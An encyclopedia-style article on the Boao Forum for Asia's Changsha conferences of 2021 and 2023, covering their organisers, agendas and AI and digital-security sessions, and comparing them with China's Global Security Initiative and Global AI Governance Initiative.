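# The Boao Forum's Global Economic Development and Security Forum in Changsha and its treatment of artificial intelligence

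## What the Changsha forum is and who runs it

The Global Economic Development and Security Forum (GEDS to its organisers, the Changsha forum for short) is a conference series of the Boao Forum for Asia (BFA), an international organisation based in Hainan province in southern China. Its two known conferences took place in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province in central China, in October 2021 and October 2023. Each brought together officials, executives and academics for three days to discuss subjects the organisers group under development and security: food supply, energy, finance, climate change and, in fewer sessions, artificial intelligence and digital security.

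### The Boao Forum for Asia

In 1998, Fidel Ramos, Bob Hawke and Morihiro Hosokawa, former leaders of the Philippines, Australia and Japan, proposed the Asian forum that became the BFA. Hu Jintao, then China's vice president, signalled support at a meeting in Beijing the following year, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. On 27 February 2001, representatives of 26 countries declared the BFA's founding in Boao, a town in Hainan. The number of founding states has since grown to 29. *Boao Forum for Asia 2025 offers insights for a shared future* (Li, 2025) gives that figure and the BFA's nickname, the "Asian Davos".

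Formally, no government controls the Boao Forum for Asia (BFA). Its *Charter* (2008), which the members ratified in November 2003, defines it as a "non-government and non-profit international organization". A general meeting of members has final authority and elects most of an eleven-seat board, on which no country may hold more than four seats. A secretary-general manages daily operations. But the charter also binds the BFA to the constitution and laws of the People's Republic of China, fixes its headquarters permanently in Boao, and reserves the vice-chairmanship for a representative of the host city. It lists government grants among the BFA's sources of income, without naming the governments or the amounts.

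The BFA's close tie to the state shows in its choice of national figures as recent vice-chairmen. They include Zhou Xiaochuan, who in 2021 was also China's chief representative to the BFA, and later Mu Hong, whom Beijing Daily's *Yin Li, Ban Ki-moon, and Mu Hong Deliver Remarks* (2025) identifies as a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the state's top political advisory body. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the opening of the annual conference in 2025, and for 2026 the organisers announced a keynote by Zhao Leji, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee, as the Chinese news site 环球网 reported. The BFA is legally separate from the Chinese government, but it works under Chinese law and owes much of its standing to the leaders Beijing sends.

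That annual conference, held in Boao each spring, is the BFA's flagship, according to the Xinhua report *博鳌亚洲论坛2027年年会拟于明年3月24日至27日举行* (吴 and 陈, 2026). It covers pressing issues in the world economy, whereas a thematic conference covers one field and can meet elsewhere in China with a local government as partner. The Hunan Provincial Government's *Changsha Ready for First BFA Global Economic Development and Security Forum* (2021) counts the Changsha forum as the third such thematic series, after those on global health and on science, technology and innovation.

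Thematic conferences can be as large as the annual conference. The first Changsha conference drew more than 2,600 participants, some of them online, while the 2025 annual conference drew about 2,000. The visible difference is the rank of the speakers. Zhang Qingli, a CPPCC vice-chairman, gave the keynote at the Changsha opening in 2021, while the annual conference in Boao can expect a vice premier or someone higher.

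### The first conference, October 2021

Li Baodong, then the BFA's secretary-general, announced the new forum in Beijing on 29 August 2019. According to CGTN's *Boao Forum to hold Global Economic Development and Security Forum* (2019), its purpose was to defend multilateralism and to give governments and companies a place to discuss problems that involve both economics and security. Li's examples included weak growth, food safety and the privacy risks of big data. This widened the BFA's remit, because the 2003 charter covers economic, social and environmental issues but doesn't include security in its objectives or list of activities.

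*Boao Forum in 2020 to focus on development and security issues* (Ouyang, 2019) reported that the organisers planned to meet in September 2020 under the theme "Concerted Action for Shared Prosperity". They expected the meeting to produce a document such as a declaration on the development and security of regional economies. The first conference opened thirteen months late, with a new theme, "Economic Security and Sustainable Development in a Changing World". The pandemic is the obvious explanation, though neither the launch reports nor the opening reports give one. The official accounts of the 2021 conference do not mention a declaration.

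The forum ran from 18 to 20 October 2021. The Hunan government had promised 30 events and more than 3,000 guests. Xinhua (2021) later reported more than 30 events and more than 2,600 attendees, online and in person.

Many of the foreign participants joined remotely. Ban Ki-moon, the former United Nations secretary-general who chairs the BFA, spoke at the opening ceremony by video. Mathias Cormann of the OECD and the former prime ministers Kevin Rudd of Australia and Yukio Hatoyama of Japan also spoke by video or telephone, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *First BFA Global Economic Development and Security Forum Opens in Changsha* (2021). Those in the hall were mainly Chinese officials and business people, with a few ambassadors, including Australia's.

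The fullest reports of the discussions come from 曹 and 彭 (2021) and their colleagues at *Hunan Daily*, the provincial newspaper. These reports give a fair idea of how loosely the word "security" was used.

- **Supply chains.** Carlos Gutierrez, a former US commerce secretary, told the session by video that the watchword had changed from low cost to resilience. He expected production to move closer to home and prices to rise as a result.
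- **Energy.** Gao Jifan, the chairman of the solar manufacturer Trina Solar, predicted that solar power would supply over 60% of China's future energy mix. The OECD's representative in Beijing answered the general optimism with a caution that economies need steady supply and can't do away with fossil fuels entirely.
- **Finance.** The economist Huang Yiping argued that regulators need money, technology and staff to match a financial system that keeps growing more complex. Wu Xiaoqiu, another economist, put more weight on building a system strong enough to recover from a crisis than on spotting each risk in advance.
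- **Carbon neutrality.** Seven speakers discussed the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. For a speaker from the Maldives, that goal decides whether island states survive.

The forum also held a session on food security, a natural subject for a province that is home to China's hybrid rice research. Rice scientist Zhao Bingran described a plan there to grow salt-tolerant rice on 6.67 million hectares and feed 100 million more people.

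The discussions were mostly about how an economy withstands shocks. The Hunan government called the non-economic part of the agenda "non-traditional security", which in Chinese usage means threats other than war between states.

### The second conference, October 2023

The second conference, from 29 to 31 October 2023, had the theme "Global Development, Shared Security". The BFA and the Hunan provincial government hosted it jointly, according to Xinhua's opening-day report, *C. China conference to focus on global development, security* (2023). In July, the organisers said they expected 3,000 attendees (Zhang, *BFA Global Economic Development and Security Forum to Be Held*, 2023). There seems to be no final count. *Boao Forum For Asia*, Cao's report from the scene for the state broadcaster, mentions only "thousands of guests".

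The best guide to the format is the advance programme, Boao Forum for Asia's *2nd Global Economic Development and Security Forum* (2023), dated 28 September. It is a plan, and sessions may have changed in the month before the event. It has five main kinds of activity:

| Activity | What the organisers scheduled |
|---|---|
| Opening plenary | Two hours on the morning of 30 October |
| Panels | Mostly 60 to 105 minutes each, on debt, pandemics, financial risk, climate, food, energy, disaster relief, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme), AI and digital security |
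| Invitation-only meetings | A closed-door roundtable for chief executives, a China-Mongolia business dialogue, a youth dialogue and several dinners |
| Exhibition | A "Global Economic Development & Security Expo", opening on 29 October |
| Business matchmaking | A tour and promotion meeting for multinational companies, then a full day of sessions in Changsha's industrial parks |

Reports confirm parts of this. Xinhua photographed visitors at the exhibition looking at a smart health monitor and a special vehicle. The youth dialogue went ahead with Ban, former Philippine president Gloria Macapagal Arroyo and eight scholars from Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College (清华大学苏世民书院). According to Cao, Ban warned the conference that once the big powers stop trusting one another, the world begins to fragment, economically as well as politically.

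There is very little information about the forum's results. The chairman promised in July that the forum would do its best to turn its findings into usable solutions. At the closing press conference, the organisers spoke of a series of "BFA Wisdom" and "BFA Solutions", but the Hunan Provincial Government's *2nd BFA-GEDS Concluded in Changsha* (2023) doesn't list any. It reports that guests called the event "high level" and "down-to-earth", but this is weak evidence because it comes from the host.

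### The leaders and what they meant by security

Most of the forum's leaders came from diplomacy, politics and finance. Ban had led the United Nations. Li Baodong, who organised the forum as secretary-general, was a career diplomat, and Zhou Xiaochuan had been governor of China's central bank. Danilo Türk, the honorary chairman, is a former president of Slovenia.

The chairman of the Changsha forum, Andy Tsang Wai-hung (Zeng Weixiong in many mainland reports), was Hong Kong's commissioner of police from January 2011 to May 2015. CGTN mentioned that post when it covered the forum's launch. By the time of the launch, Tsang was deputy director of China's National Narcotics Control Commission, and he still held that position when he hosted the 2021 plenary.

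Tsang had a broad idea of security. According to Ouyang, he named three sources of danger at the launch: trade disputes and protectionism; terrorism, drug trafficking and organised crime; and new technology, with its threats to networks, data and privacy. He called for better cooperation between law enforcement agencies, among other measures, and said it is hard to concentrate on development without a safe and stable environment.

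Most panels at both conferences were about economics, so it would be easy to overstate the importance of one man's career. But policing was a recurring theme in the 2023 programme. One session, "Peace: Responsibility of the Police and Expectation of the Society", was due to cover how police and companies could support each other in "building a peaceful China" and in fighting cybercrime. No session on that programme was about arms control or military conflict. Security at Changsha meant steady supplies, sound banks and public order, with the state as the natural provider of all three.

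Hunan's leaders used the word in much the same way. Governor Mao Weiming told the 2021 plenary that the province would put "equal emphasis on development and security", a standard formula in Chinese policy meaning that growth and protection from risk must go together. As summarized in the Hunan Provincial Government's *Plenary Meeting of First BFA Global Economic Development and Security Forum* (2021), his speech applied the formula to industrial self-reliance, breakthroughs in core technologies, early warning of financial risks, and safeguards for food, energy and public health.

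### What Hunan and Changsha wanted

A week before the first conference, Zheng Ping, who headed Changsha's commerce bureau and the management of its free trade zone, said in an interview that the forum would publicise the city, help bring in funds, technologies and projects, and improve Changsha's "international style". Zheng also tied the event to Hunan province's strategy of becoming a centre of reform and opening-up in China's interior, far from the ports where the country's opening to foreign trade began. The city was running a promotional video at Beijing's main airport and in Times Square in New York.

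Part of the 2021 programme directly served local interests. Three events, on intelligent manufacturing, food safety and free trade zones, had what the Hunan government called "Changsha elements". *Hunan Daily* described the free trade zone event as close to a free consultation. One speaker advised Hunan to try out some of the rules of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. Another suggested that Changsha use its popularity on Chinese social media to build brands for African farm products.

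The organizers promoted Changsha even more openly before the second conference. In March 2023 the BFA and the Changsha government held a lunch during the annual conference in Boao, where a vice mayor briefed the guests on the city. The Hunan Provincial Government's *Second BFA Forum on Global Economic Development, Security to Be Held* (2023) describes the lunch as an event promoting Changsha. Two months later the BFA and the province held a promotion conference in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, spoke there, as did Tsang and the chairman of the Chinese General Chamber of Commerce, and another Changsha vice mayor presented the city, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *Promotion Conference for 2nd BFA Global Economic Development and Security Forum* (2023).

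The 2023 conference also included business matchmaking. On the last day, the programme scheduled company visits in the industrial parks from nine in the morning until five, hours after the closing press conference. One group was for electronics and AI firms. It is unclear whether the matchmaking produced any investment, because the official reports on the two conferences give no figures for deals.

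### After 2023

No record of a third conference has been found in English or Chinese as of December 2026. If the two-year interval had held, it would have taken place in autumn 2025. 星辰在线's *世界的镜头对准长沙，长沙的镜头对准哪里？* (2026), a commentary on Changsha's international role, lists gatherings the city hosted between October and early December 2026, including a computing conference, a youth forum and a meeting of world broadcasters, but does not mention the Boao event. This is weak evidence that no third conference took place, since the article picks examples and deals almost entirely with 2026.

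The BFA has remained active. It held a health forum in Beijing in July 2025 and a conference in Perth, Australia, in July 2026, the latter listed in 上海财经大学's *最新动态* (2026). It has tentatively scheduled its next annual conference for 24 to 27 March 2027, and Zhang Jun has replaced Li Baodong as secretary-general. The Changsha series may have lapsed or may only be dormant, since the lack of a record does not prove that the BFA ended it.

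## What the sessions on AI and digital security covered

### Technology at the 2021 conference

Judging by local press reports, speakers at Changsha in 2021 worried more about the supply of technology than about its dangers. At the panel on supply chains, Huang He, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte, said the pandemic was most likely to reshape the chains for chips, high-value products and goods essential to the economy and daily life. Cao and Peng (2021) and their colleagues at *Hunan Daily* linked such remarks to national policy. In December 2020, China's annual economic planning meeting had called for more "autonomous and controllable" supply chains, a standard phrase for reducing dependence on foreign suppliers.

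Huang also said that a billion people had called up their health codes more than 40 billion times in a year. These phone passes controlled movement in China during the pandemic. Huang expected big data to bring new rules on data security and accuracy, and thought the rules might create an opportunity for companies.

AI came up in a panel titled "A New Technological Revolution: Disruption or Integration?", where the organisers had speakers pick a side. Esko Aho, a former prime minister of Finland, chose disruption. Dan Vahdat, the founder of the health technology firm Huma, replied that no technology disrupts anything by itself and that new industries come from combining several technologies. Dong Mingzhu, the president of the appliance maker Gree, advised traditional manufacturers to change before others forced them to.

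Du Lan, a senior vice-president of iFlytek, one of China's leading AI companies, compared AI to a bee that pollinates crops as it gathers honey. She argued that AI works inside every other industry and helps it grow, rather than being a single technology. The only danger mentioned in the newspaper's account of this panel is failing to adapt.

At a panel on cities and villages, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, a UN assistant secretary-general, said that closing the gap between city and countryside also meant closing the digital divide, because digital technology matters for economic security and society's resilience. Du Lan, who also spoke at the panel, named education and medical care as the most basic resources for rural people.

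*Hunan Daily* published a page on seven of the panels, none of which was about digital security. The programme included other sessions, so one of those may have covered the subject.

### The two AI sessions planned for 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two conferences, and two panels at the second were mostly about AI. The Boao Forum for Asia's advance programme shows what the organisers planned for them.

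The longer panel was "Sustainable Development and Risk Management in the AIGC Age". AIGC stands for "artificial intelligence generated content", the usual Chinese term for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. The term was very new in Chinese academia. Wuhan University Library's *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）主题论文分析* (2024) counted 335 papers on the subject in China's main academic database in 2022 and 3,188 in 2023.

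The organisers gave the panel 160 minutes on the morning of 29 October, about twice the usual length. The slot was awkward because it overlapped with the opening press conference and the opening of the exhibition, and came a day before the opening plenary. The organisers listed four topics for the panel.

The first topic was "Ethical governance in the AIGC age". "Ethical governance" has a fairly definite meaning in Chinese policy. In its *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (2023), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, defined AI ethics as the values and rules of conduct that people should follow when they research, design, develop, provide or use AI. Ethical governance involves government, companies and others at every stage of a system's life, and the institute described it as a way to coordinate AI's development with its security. It associated generative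 AI with bias, invasion of privacy, unclear responsibility and false content. The report appeared two months after the forum, so it is a guide to how Chinese institutions used the phrase but can't show what the panel discussed.

The next topic was the opportunities and challenges of a "new human-machine era led by AI digital human". A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks and talks like a person and can, for example, present a broadcast or answer customers. Generative AI made such figures much cheaper to run, since a model could write their lines as they spoke. The industry around them was lively in 2023. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, a forum was devoted to AI-generated content (AIGC) and digital humans, and firms and research institutions launched a regional industry alliance there.

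The term "AGI" in the third topic, "Risk prevention and crisis management of large AGI models", is easy to misread. A large model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of data and usable for many tasks. In English, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means something much stronger, an AI that equals people at nearly all intellectual work. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean this, but is literally closer to "general-purpose AI". No Chinese version of the programme has been found, so the Chinese wording for "AGI" is unknown.

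Chinese usage that year was loose enough to allow either reading:

- At an internet security conference in August 2023, the engineer Wu Hequan used "general AI" for systems in which a single model might serve many kinds of business, as Ma (2023), in *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局*, reported.
- In *Hunan Daily* six weeks before the forum, Huang and Xie (2023) opened a report on a computing conference with the remark that 通用人工智能 was drawing near, which suggests something still to come.
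- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research kept the two ideas apart. In an undated text on large models, it treated ChatGPT as a first glimmer of AGI and put the real thing ten or even twenty years away.

The organisers probably meant large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Companies and regulators need "crisis management" when a system already in use goes wrong, and it would be an odd priority for machines that many Chinese experts thought were decades away. This is a guess from context, but the phrase alone is weak evidence that anyone at Changsha planned to discuss human-level AI.

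The last topic, "Procedural safeguards and evaluation systems of smart contracts", seems out of place. A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out an agreement once its conditions are met. For example, it might pay an illustrator each time someone buys a copy of a picture. The program is stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Safeguards matter because the program will also carry out any mistakes in its terms, and the results can be hard to undo.

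Cao Heng, the founder of the blockchain company Bianjie, linked blockchain to AI-generated content (AIGC) at the Shanghai forum in July. He said AIGC makes it harder to establish who someone is and who owns what, and that blockchains could help with both. Finet (2023) published the speech as company publicity, so it is better evidence of how the industry was marketing the two technologies together than of how well they work together.

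The other AI panel, "Technology for the Good", had 75 minutes on the last morning, 31 October. The organisers began their outline by calling AI a "disruptive technology" whose risks had caused great concern. They noted that governments and international organisations were working on regulations and standards, but didn't name any of the risks or rules. Their first question was how to make technology help with sustainable development and other challenges. Their second was how the "second half" of the internet in general would change production, life and work. In Chinese business talk, "second half" means the stage when most consumers are already online and the internet spreads to factories, cities and physical goods.

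Only part of this panel was about AI, and it clashed with other events. The closing press conference was due to start at 11:30 in another hall on the same floor, half an hour before the panel was due to end. The electronics and AI companies in the matchmaking group were supposed to be away on their visits during the panel.

### Digital security, policing, infrastructure and business

Technology played quite different roles in other sessions. The organisers did not sort the sessions by these roles, but the outlines make it possible to do so.

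| Session | Time allotted | Role of technology in the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Development and Risk Management in the AIGC Age | 160 minutes | Mainly a source of risk |
| Technology for the Good | 75 minutes | A source of risk and a tool for development |
| Construction of Security Ecosystem in the Age of Digital Economy | 60 minutes | A source of risk, and a business for security firms |
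| Peace: Responsibility of the Police and Expectation of the Society | 90 minutes | A means of crime and a tool for police |
| New Economy, New Infrastructure | 75 minutes | Infrastructure |
| Electronic Information and AI Technology Industries | 8 hours, including company visits | A business seeking partners and investment |

The digital security session, held on the afternoon of 30 October, had five topics on its one-hour agenda, ranging from the general challenges of the digital economy to international cooperation. One topic was how government should regulate the "healthy development" of cyber security and digital security, and another was how companies could contribute technology, talent and innovation.

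Some of the wording came from national policy. In February 2023 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for a "Digital China". A diagram of the plan in Zhang Pingwen's *数字生态指数* (2023), a Peking University lecture, includes a system for digital technology innovation and a "digital security barrier". One of the organisers' topics likewise combined promoting innovation in digital technology with building a strong "digital security barrier". The session's title also used the word "ecosystem". In his lecture, Zhang treated data as the central element of a digital ecosystem, and government, companies and society as the actors in it. On that view, the state and private firms share responsibility for security, with the state setting the terms.

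The outline for this session does not mention AI, but AI was the main subject of the August security conference that Ma covered. Shang Bing, the head of the Internet Society of China, warned there that generative AI brought data leaks, false information and discrimination by algorithms. The Changsha organisers held the AI and digital security sessions in separate rooms on separate days, so someone who attended only the security session might have heard nothing about how one affects the other.

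The organisers asked speakers at the 29 October session on police and companies to discuss how technology had changed cooperation between the two, and what its limitations were. They also asked how to fight cybercrime along its "full chain", which in Chinese policing means pursuing both the person who commits a crime and everyone who makes it possible, such as those who supply stolen data or move the money. Other questions were about "precise prevention" and "policing modernization" through digital tools.

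Better tools for the police might well reduce online fraud, but they also give the police more information about people who have done nothing wrong, particularly when companies share their data. That problem could be discussed under "limitations and shortcomings" in the outline, which does not mention privacy or any check on police powers. The word "privacy" appears nowhere in the 2023 programme, although both Li Baodong and Andy Tsang had cited privacy as a reason for creating the forum in 2019.

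The infrastructure session treated AI more optimistically. The organisers listed it with high-voltage power lines, urban railways, car chargers, 5G base stations, data centres and the industrial internet. Chinese planners usually group these together as "new infrastructure", meaning things a government should help build because the rest of the economy will depend on them. The session's questions were about what features the new infrastructure should have and what countries could learn from one another. None was about what happens when it fails, even though the economy's dependence on it would make failures more damaging.

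The forum gave the most time to AI as a business. On the afternoon of 30 October, the organisers scheduled a meeting to promote Changsha's "high-end industries" to multinational companies, starting at the same time as the digital security session. For the next day's visits, they divided the companies into six groups, including one for electronics and AI and another for intelligent manufacturing, energy storage and new materials. A foreign executive could have spent all of 31 October on AI as an investment and at most 75 minutes on its risks, though the comparison is a bit unfair because company visits take longer than panel discussions.

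Technology also had a smaller part in other sessions. "Smart agriculture" was on the food security agenda, and a session on business confidence listed "dramatic public opinions on the Internet" among the things that made entrepreneurs feel insecure. The first afternoon also included a dialogue for science and technology entrepreneurs, but the programme gives no topics for it.

### What speakers said in 2023

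The forum's only known speech about AI was given on 29 October at the Asian Capital Market Development Summit, a finance event whose outline doesn't mention AI. The speaker was Chen Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Communist Party secretary of a university in Changsha. According to Hunan University of Technology and Business' *Academician Chen Xiaohong Invited to Attend and Deliver A Speech* (2023), she called AI the "core engine" of a group of technologies that also included advanced computing, digital twins (virtual copies of real objects), blockchain and the metaverse.

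Chen's main subject was financial technology. She argued that how well a country's financial sector used these tools would be an important part of its competitiveness, and that China had become one of the leaders because of its huge home market and strong companies. She then listed ten trends. Several were about safety: regulation that adapts to new products, more self-discipline in the industry, and risk control as the industry's "lifeline". Another was that gaining influence over international standards was becoming more urgent.

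Chen's speech applied the forum's pairing of development and security to one industry. The risks she discussed were those of finance, and the university's summary doesn't mention AI models themselves going wrong. The university, which employs Chen, put the conference's attendance at more than 2,500 and said her speech won "unanimous praise". Its summary is a reasonable guide to what she talked about, but the claim of praise is poor evidence of how the audience received the speech.

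Technology also came up at the youth dialogue that day. Pan Qingzhong, the executive vice-dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University, said that technology lets people connect anytime and anywhere while their hearts grow further apart. Sophia Santi Guevara, a scholar at the college, listed the digital divide, unemployment and regional conflict among the problems that call for young people to act. Neither is reported to have discussed AI.

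No Chinese-language account of the speeches at the AIGC panel, "Technology for the Good" or the digital security session has turned up, and the panellists' names are unknown. Local newspapers may have covered these sessions, as *Hunan Daily* covered the panels in 2021. Reporters attended other sessions in 2023. Xinhua (2023), for example, quoted a former vice minister, Zheng Guoguang, on international cooperation in emergency management.

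The BFA has left much better records of AI panels at its annual conference. Boao Forum for Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) names the moderator and all six panellists at a 2017 panel and summarises their main points. In March 2024, five months after Changsha, the annual conference held a panel called "AIGC Reshaping the World". Xinhua's *Experts at Boao forum express optimism about AI but urge oversight* (2024) reported that its speakers were hopeful about AI and wanted stronger supervision. One of them was Zhang Yaqin, the dean of the Tsinghua institute that put AGI ten or twenty years away. The Changsha speakers may have said much the same, but the panels' agendas don't show whether they did.

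### What the agenda left out

The 2023 programme has no item on people losing control of AI systems, on military AI, or on testing AI models for dangerous abilities before release. The only "evaluation systems" it lists are for smart contracts. It also has no item on chips, which were a worry in 2021.

Some of these gaps may only be in the wording. A 160-minute panel on a topic as broad as risk prevention for large models could easily have covered both testing and loss of control. Loss of control was also a familiar idea in China. Ma's August report began with the possibility that generative AI could bring disaster to human society if it got out of control.

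The programme had no session on armed conflict, which would have made military AI harder to include. Timing may also partly explain its absence from the programme. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks major powers to be careful with military AI and calls for AI to be controllable, came out in October, after the date on the organisers' programme. Speakers could still have raised it at the forum.

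### Reports, declarations and deals

In an interview in spring 2023, Tsang told Changsha Evening News that a discussion without a conclusion is empty talk. He wanted each of the forum's moderators to draw conclusions out of the speakers, and the organisers to go through the transcripts afterwards, write up clear findings and turn them into solutions that anyone could use. He thought anything less would waste the experts' time, but admitted that even the world's top forums needed to improve on this.

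There is no sign that the AI sessions met that standard. The Hunan Provincial Government's account of the closing press conference includes no findings on AI. The press conference was due to start before "Technology for the Good" ended, so the organisers probably could not have included that panel's conclusions. No report or declaration on AI from the conference has turned up, nor has any deal from the electronics and AI matchmaking. The organisers scheduled a separate press conference only for the Belt and Road Initiative.

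Another Chinese conference, the World Internet Conference, did produce a document on AI little more than a week later, at its November summit in the eastern town of Wuzhen. *发展负责任的生成式人工智能* (2023) is a research report and consensus document on responsible generative AI. Its contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as IBM, Cisco and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They warned that unequal development of the technology could widen gaps in growth and called for a global effort to develop it responsibly, Global Times reported in *China releases research paper on developing responsible generative AI* (2023).

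The World Internet Conference had an AI working group to write its document. The Changsha programme has no drafting meeting or working group for AI. Without either, a panel that meets once for an hour or two is unlikely to produce an agreed text.

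## How the forum's approach compares with China's security and AI initiatives

### The Global Security Initiative

On 21 April 2022, Xi Jinping proposed the Global Security Initiative (GSI), a statement of China's principles for international security. He did so by video link at the opening of the BFA's annual conference, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Delivers a Keynote Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2022). The Changsha forum may belong to the same project, since it is also a BFA event and pairs development with security, but nobody at the 2023 conference is known to have said so.

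The details of the GSI came ten months after Xi's speech, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). It has six principles, which the ministry calls commitments:

- a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security
- respect for every country's sovereignty and territory
- respect for the UN Charter
- attention to the "legitimate security concerns" of all countries
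- settlement of disputes through dialogue
- attention to non-military threats as well as military ones

The ministry also endorsed "indivisible security", the idea that no country should make itself safer at another's expense. It called security and development indivisible too. On this view, countries can't prosper amid conflict, and development removes some of its causes.

The paper lists 20 priorities for cooperation, one of which covers AI and "other emerging technologies". Under it, the ministry called for stronger international governance to prevent and manage security risks, through a mechanism open to many countries and standards that most of them accept. The ministry referred to earlier Chinese position papers on military AI and AI ethics, but didn't name specific risks or explain what the mechanism would do. Other priorities include global rules on data and research into how new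 technologies affect counterterrorism.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China set out a much fuller position on AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative, released in October 2023, less than two weeks before the second Changsha conference. The initiative has a preamble and eleven non-binding proposals. The preamble calls for countries to give "equal emphasis" to development and security (发展和安全并重). It also repeats the GSI's phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" word for word, so the two initiatives are clearly linked.

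The initiative is fairly specific about risk. It proposes a system for testing and evaluating AI by level of risk, with rules that vary accordingly. Under the initiative, developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Other proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethical review and the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.

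The proposals on sovereignty are more political. Under these, anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey its laws, and nobody should use an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's "social system" and "social order". This would protect a small country from foreign propaganda, but a government could also invoke it against a foreign chatbot that answers questions about banned subjects.

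The initiative also calls for all countries, whatever their size or political system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that cut AI supply chains. The United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China, is the obvious target, though the text doesn't name it. The initiative also calls for developing countries to have a greater say in global AI governance and to receive aid to close the gap in technology and in the ability to regulate it. China supports United Nations discussions on a new international body for AI.

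### What the dates rule out

The GSI can't be the reason the BFA founded the Changsha forum. Li Baodong announced the forum in August 2019, and its first conference took place six months before Xi's speech. At that conference, Governor Mao Weiming was already promising "equal emphasis on development and security" (the provincial government's English translation).

The Hunan Provincial Government attributed similar language to foreign guests at the 2021 plenary. It summarized the speeches of Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and ministers from Finland and Senegal together, and attributed to them the line "We must coordinate development and security". All three are unlikely to have chosen the same standard Chinese policy phrase, so the summary is better evidence of the host's vocabulary than of theirs.

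A shared origin in the overall national security concept (总体国家安全观), which Xi introduced in 2014, would explain most of the resemblance. This doctrine extends national security well beyond defence. Yu Tiejun (2024), in *全球安全倡议*, described the GSI as the extension of the doctrine to international affairs. Yu, who heads Peking University's institute for international and strategic studies, noted that the doctrine's list of key areas had grown from 11 to 20. By 2019, then, it was already normal in China to discuss many subjects besides defence as security matters.

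The GSI may well have influenced the second conference, since the initiative was 18 months old by then. The AI initiative came too late to shape the agenda because, according to Zhang, the organisers had named AI-generated content as a topic by July 2023.

### How closely the wording matches

The conference theme moved closer to the GSI between 2021 and 2023, changing from "Economic Security and Sustainable Development in a Changing World" to "Global Development, Shared Security". The newer theme is broader and sounds more like diplomacy, and its English wording resembles the concept paper's "community of shared security for mankind".

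The match is looser in Chinese, where the theme used 共享安全 (roughly "security enjoyed together") rather than the GSI's usual term, 共同安全 ("common security"). The organisers could easily have used the GSI's term if they had wanted to advertise the initiative.

The subjects overlap too. The last four of the GSI's 20 priorities cover public health; food and energy; transnational crime; and climate change and supply chains. The 2023 programme covered all of these in some form, but several had been on the agenda in 2021, before the GSI existed. The Changsha programme did not cover the GSI's diplomatic and military subjects, such as nuclear weapons, peacekeeping and the war in Ukraine.

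For AI, the comparison looks like this:

| Subject | GSI concept paper, February 2023 | Changsha programme, September 2023 | AI initiative, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Prevention and management of "potential security risks" | Risk prevention and crisis management for large models | Testing by level of risk; human control |
| Ethics | A reference to China's position paper | "Ethical governance in the AIGC age" | Guidelines, reviews and accountability |
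| Military AI | A reference to China's position paper | None | Caution, especially by major powers |
| Sovereignty | A general principle, not specific to AI | None | Obedience to local law; no interference through AI |
| Developing countries | 5,000 training places for security professionals | None in the AI sessions | Equal rights, aid and a greater say in governance |
| Crime | Police cooperation and training | Police and companies against cybercrime | Action against criminal misuse of AI |

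The closest match in wording is between the panel title "Technology for the Good" and the initiative's slogan 智能向善, or "AI for good". The forum and the initiative also both connect AI with sustainable development. But "for good" was a common phrase in the technology industry, and almost any discussion of AI in 2023 would have included ethics and risk.

Much of the AI initiative is about power between countries: who makes the rules, who may buy the technology and who can cut off the supply. The planned AI sessions at Changsha were mainly about problems for companies and regulators. The programme gave no clear sign that China was about to propose a new international order for AI.

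### What officials said

The full opening speeches from October 2023 have not been found. Cao's television report includes a short clip of Li Baodong, who called global development and shared security "the common aspiration of people of all countries". Li doesn't mention the GSI in the clip, nor does Ban Ki-moon in his. The two clips are not enough to establish that the speeches left it out, and any Chinese official who spoke may well have named it.

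Other statements from the organisers support the same reading. Tsang, the chairman, told Changsha Evening News that spring that the forum answered a worldwide concern about how to coordinate economic development with security, but did not bring up the GSI. Danilo Türk, the honorary chairman, met Hunan's party secretary on the first day of the conference. According to the Hunan Provincial Government's *Secretary Shen Meets with Guests Attending 2nd BFA-GEDS* (2023), Türk cited Xi's recent promise to open China's economy further and said the forum paid special attention to developing security, peace and the economy together. The account does not mention the GSI, although the meeting would have been a good opportunity to raise it.

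The Boao Forum for Asia scheduled a panel and a press conference on the Belt and Road Initiative, and used Xi's slogan about a "community of human destiny" in the outline of a finance event. The absence of the Global Security Initiative (GSI) from the programme is therefore more significant than it would be if the programme had contained no official language.

Beijing also had another venue for promoting the GSI that week. The Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference, opened in the capital on 30 October, the same day as the Changsha plenary. Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, gave the keynote. *World security leaders gather in Beijing for talks* (2023), from the state broadcaster CGTN, presented the forum as a meeting about the GSI.

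On 31 October, a foreign ministry speaker there counted the new AI initiative among the achievements of the Global Security Initiative (GSI). The speech, *Jointly Implementing the Global Security Initiative For Lasting Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), lists forums that China was developing for security dialogue but doesn't include Changsha, where the second conference was closing that day. The concept paper's list also omits Changsha, though the ministry left room for "other international dialogue platforms".

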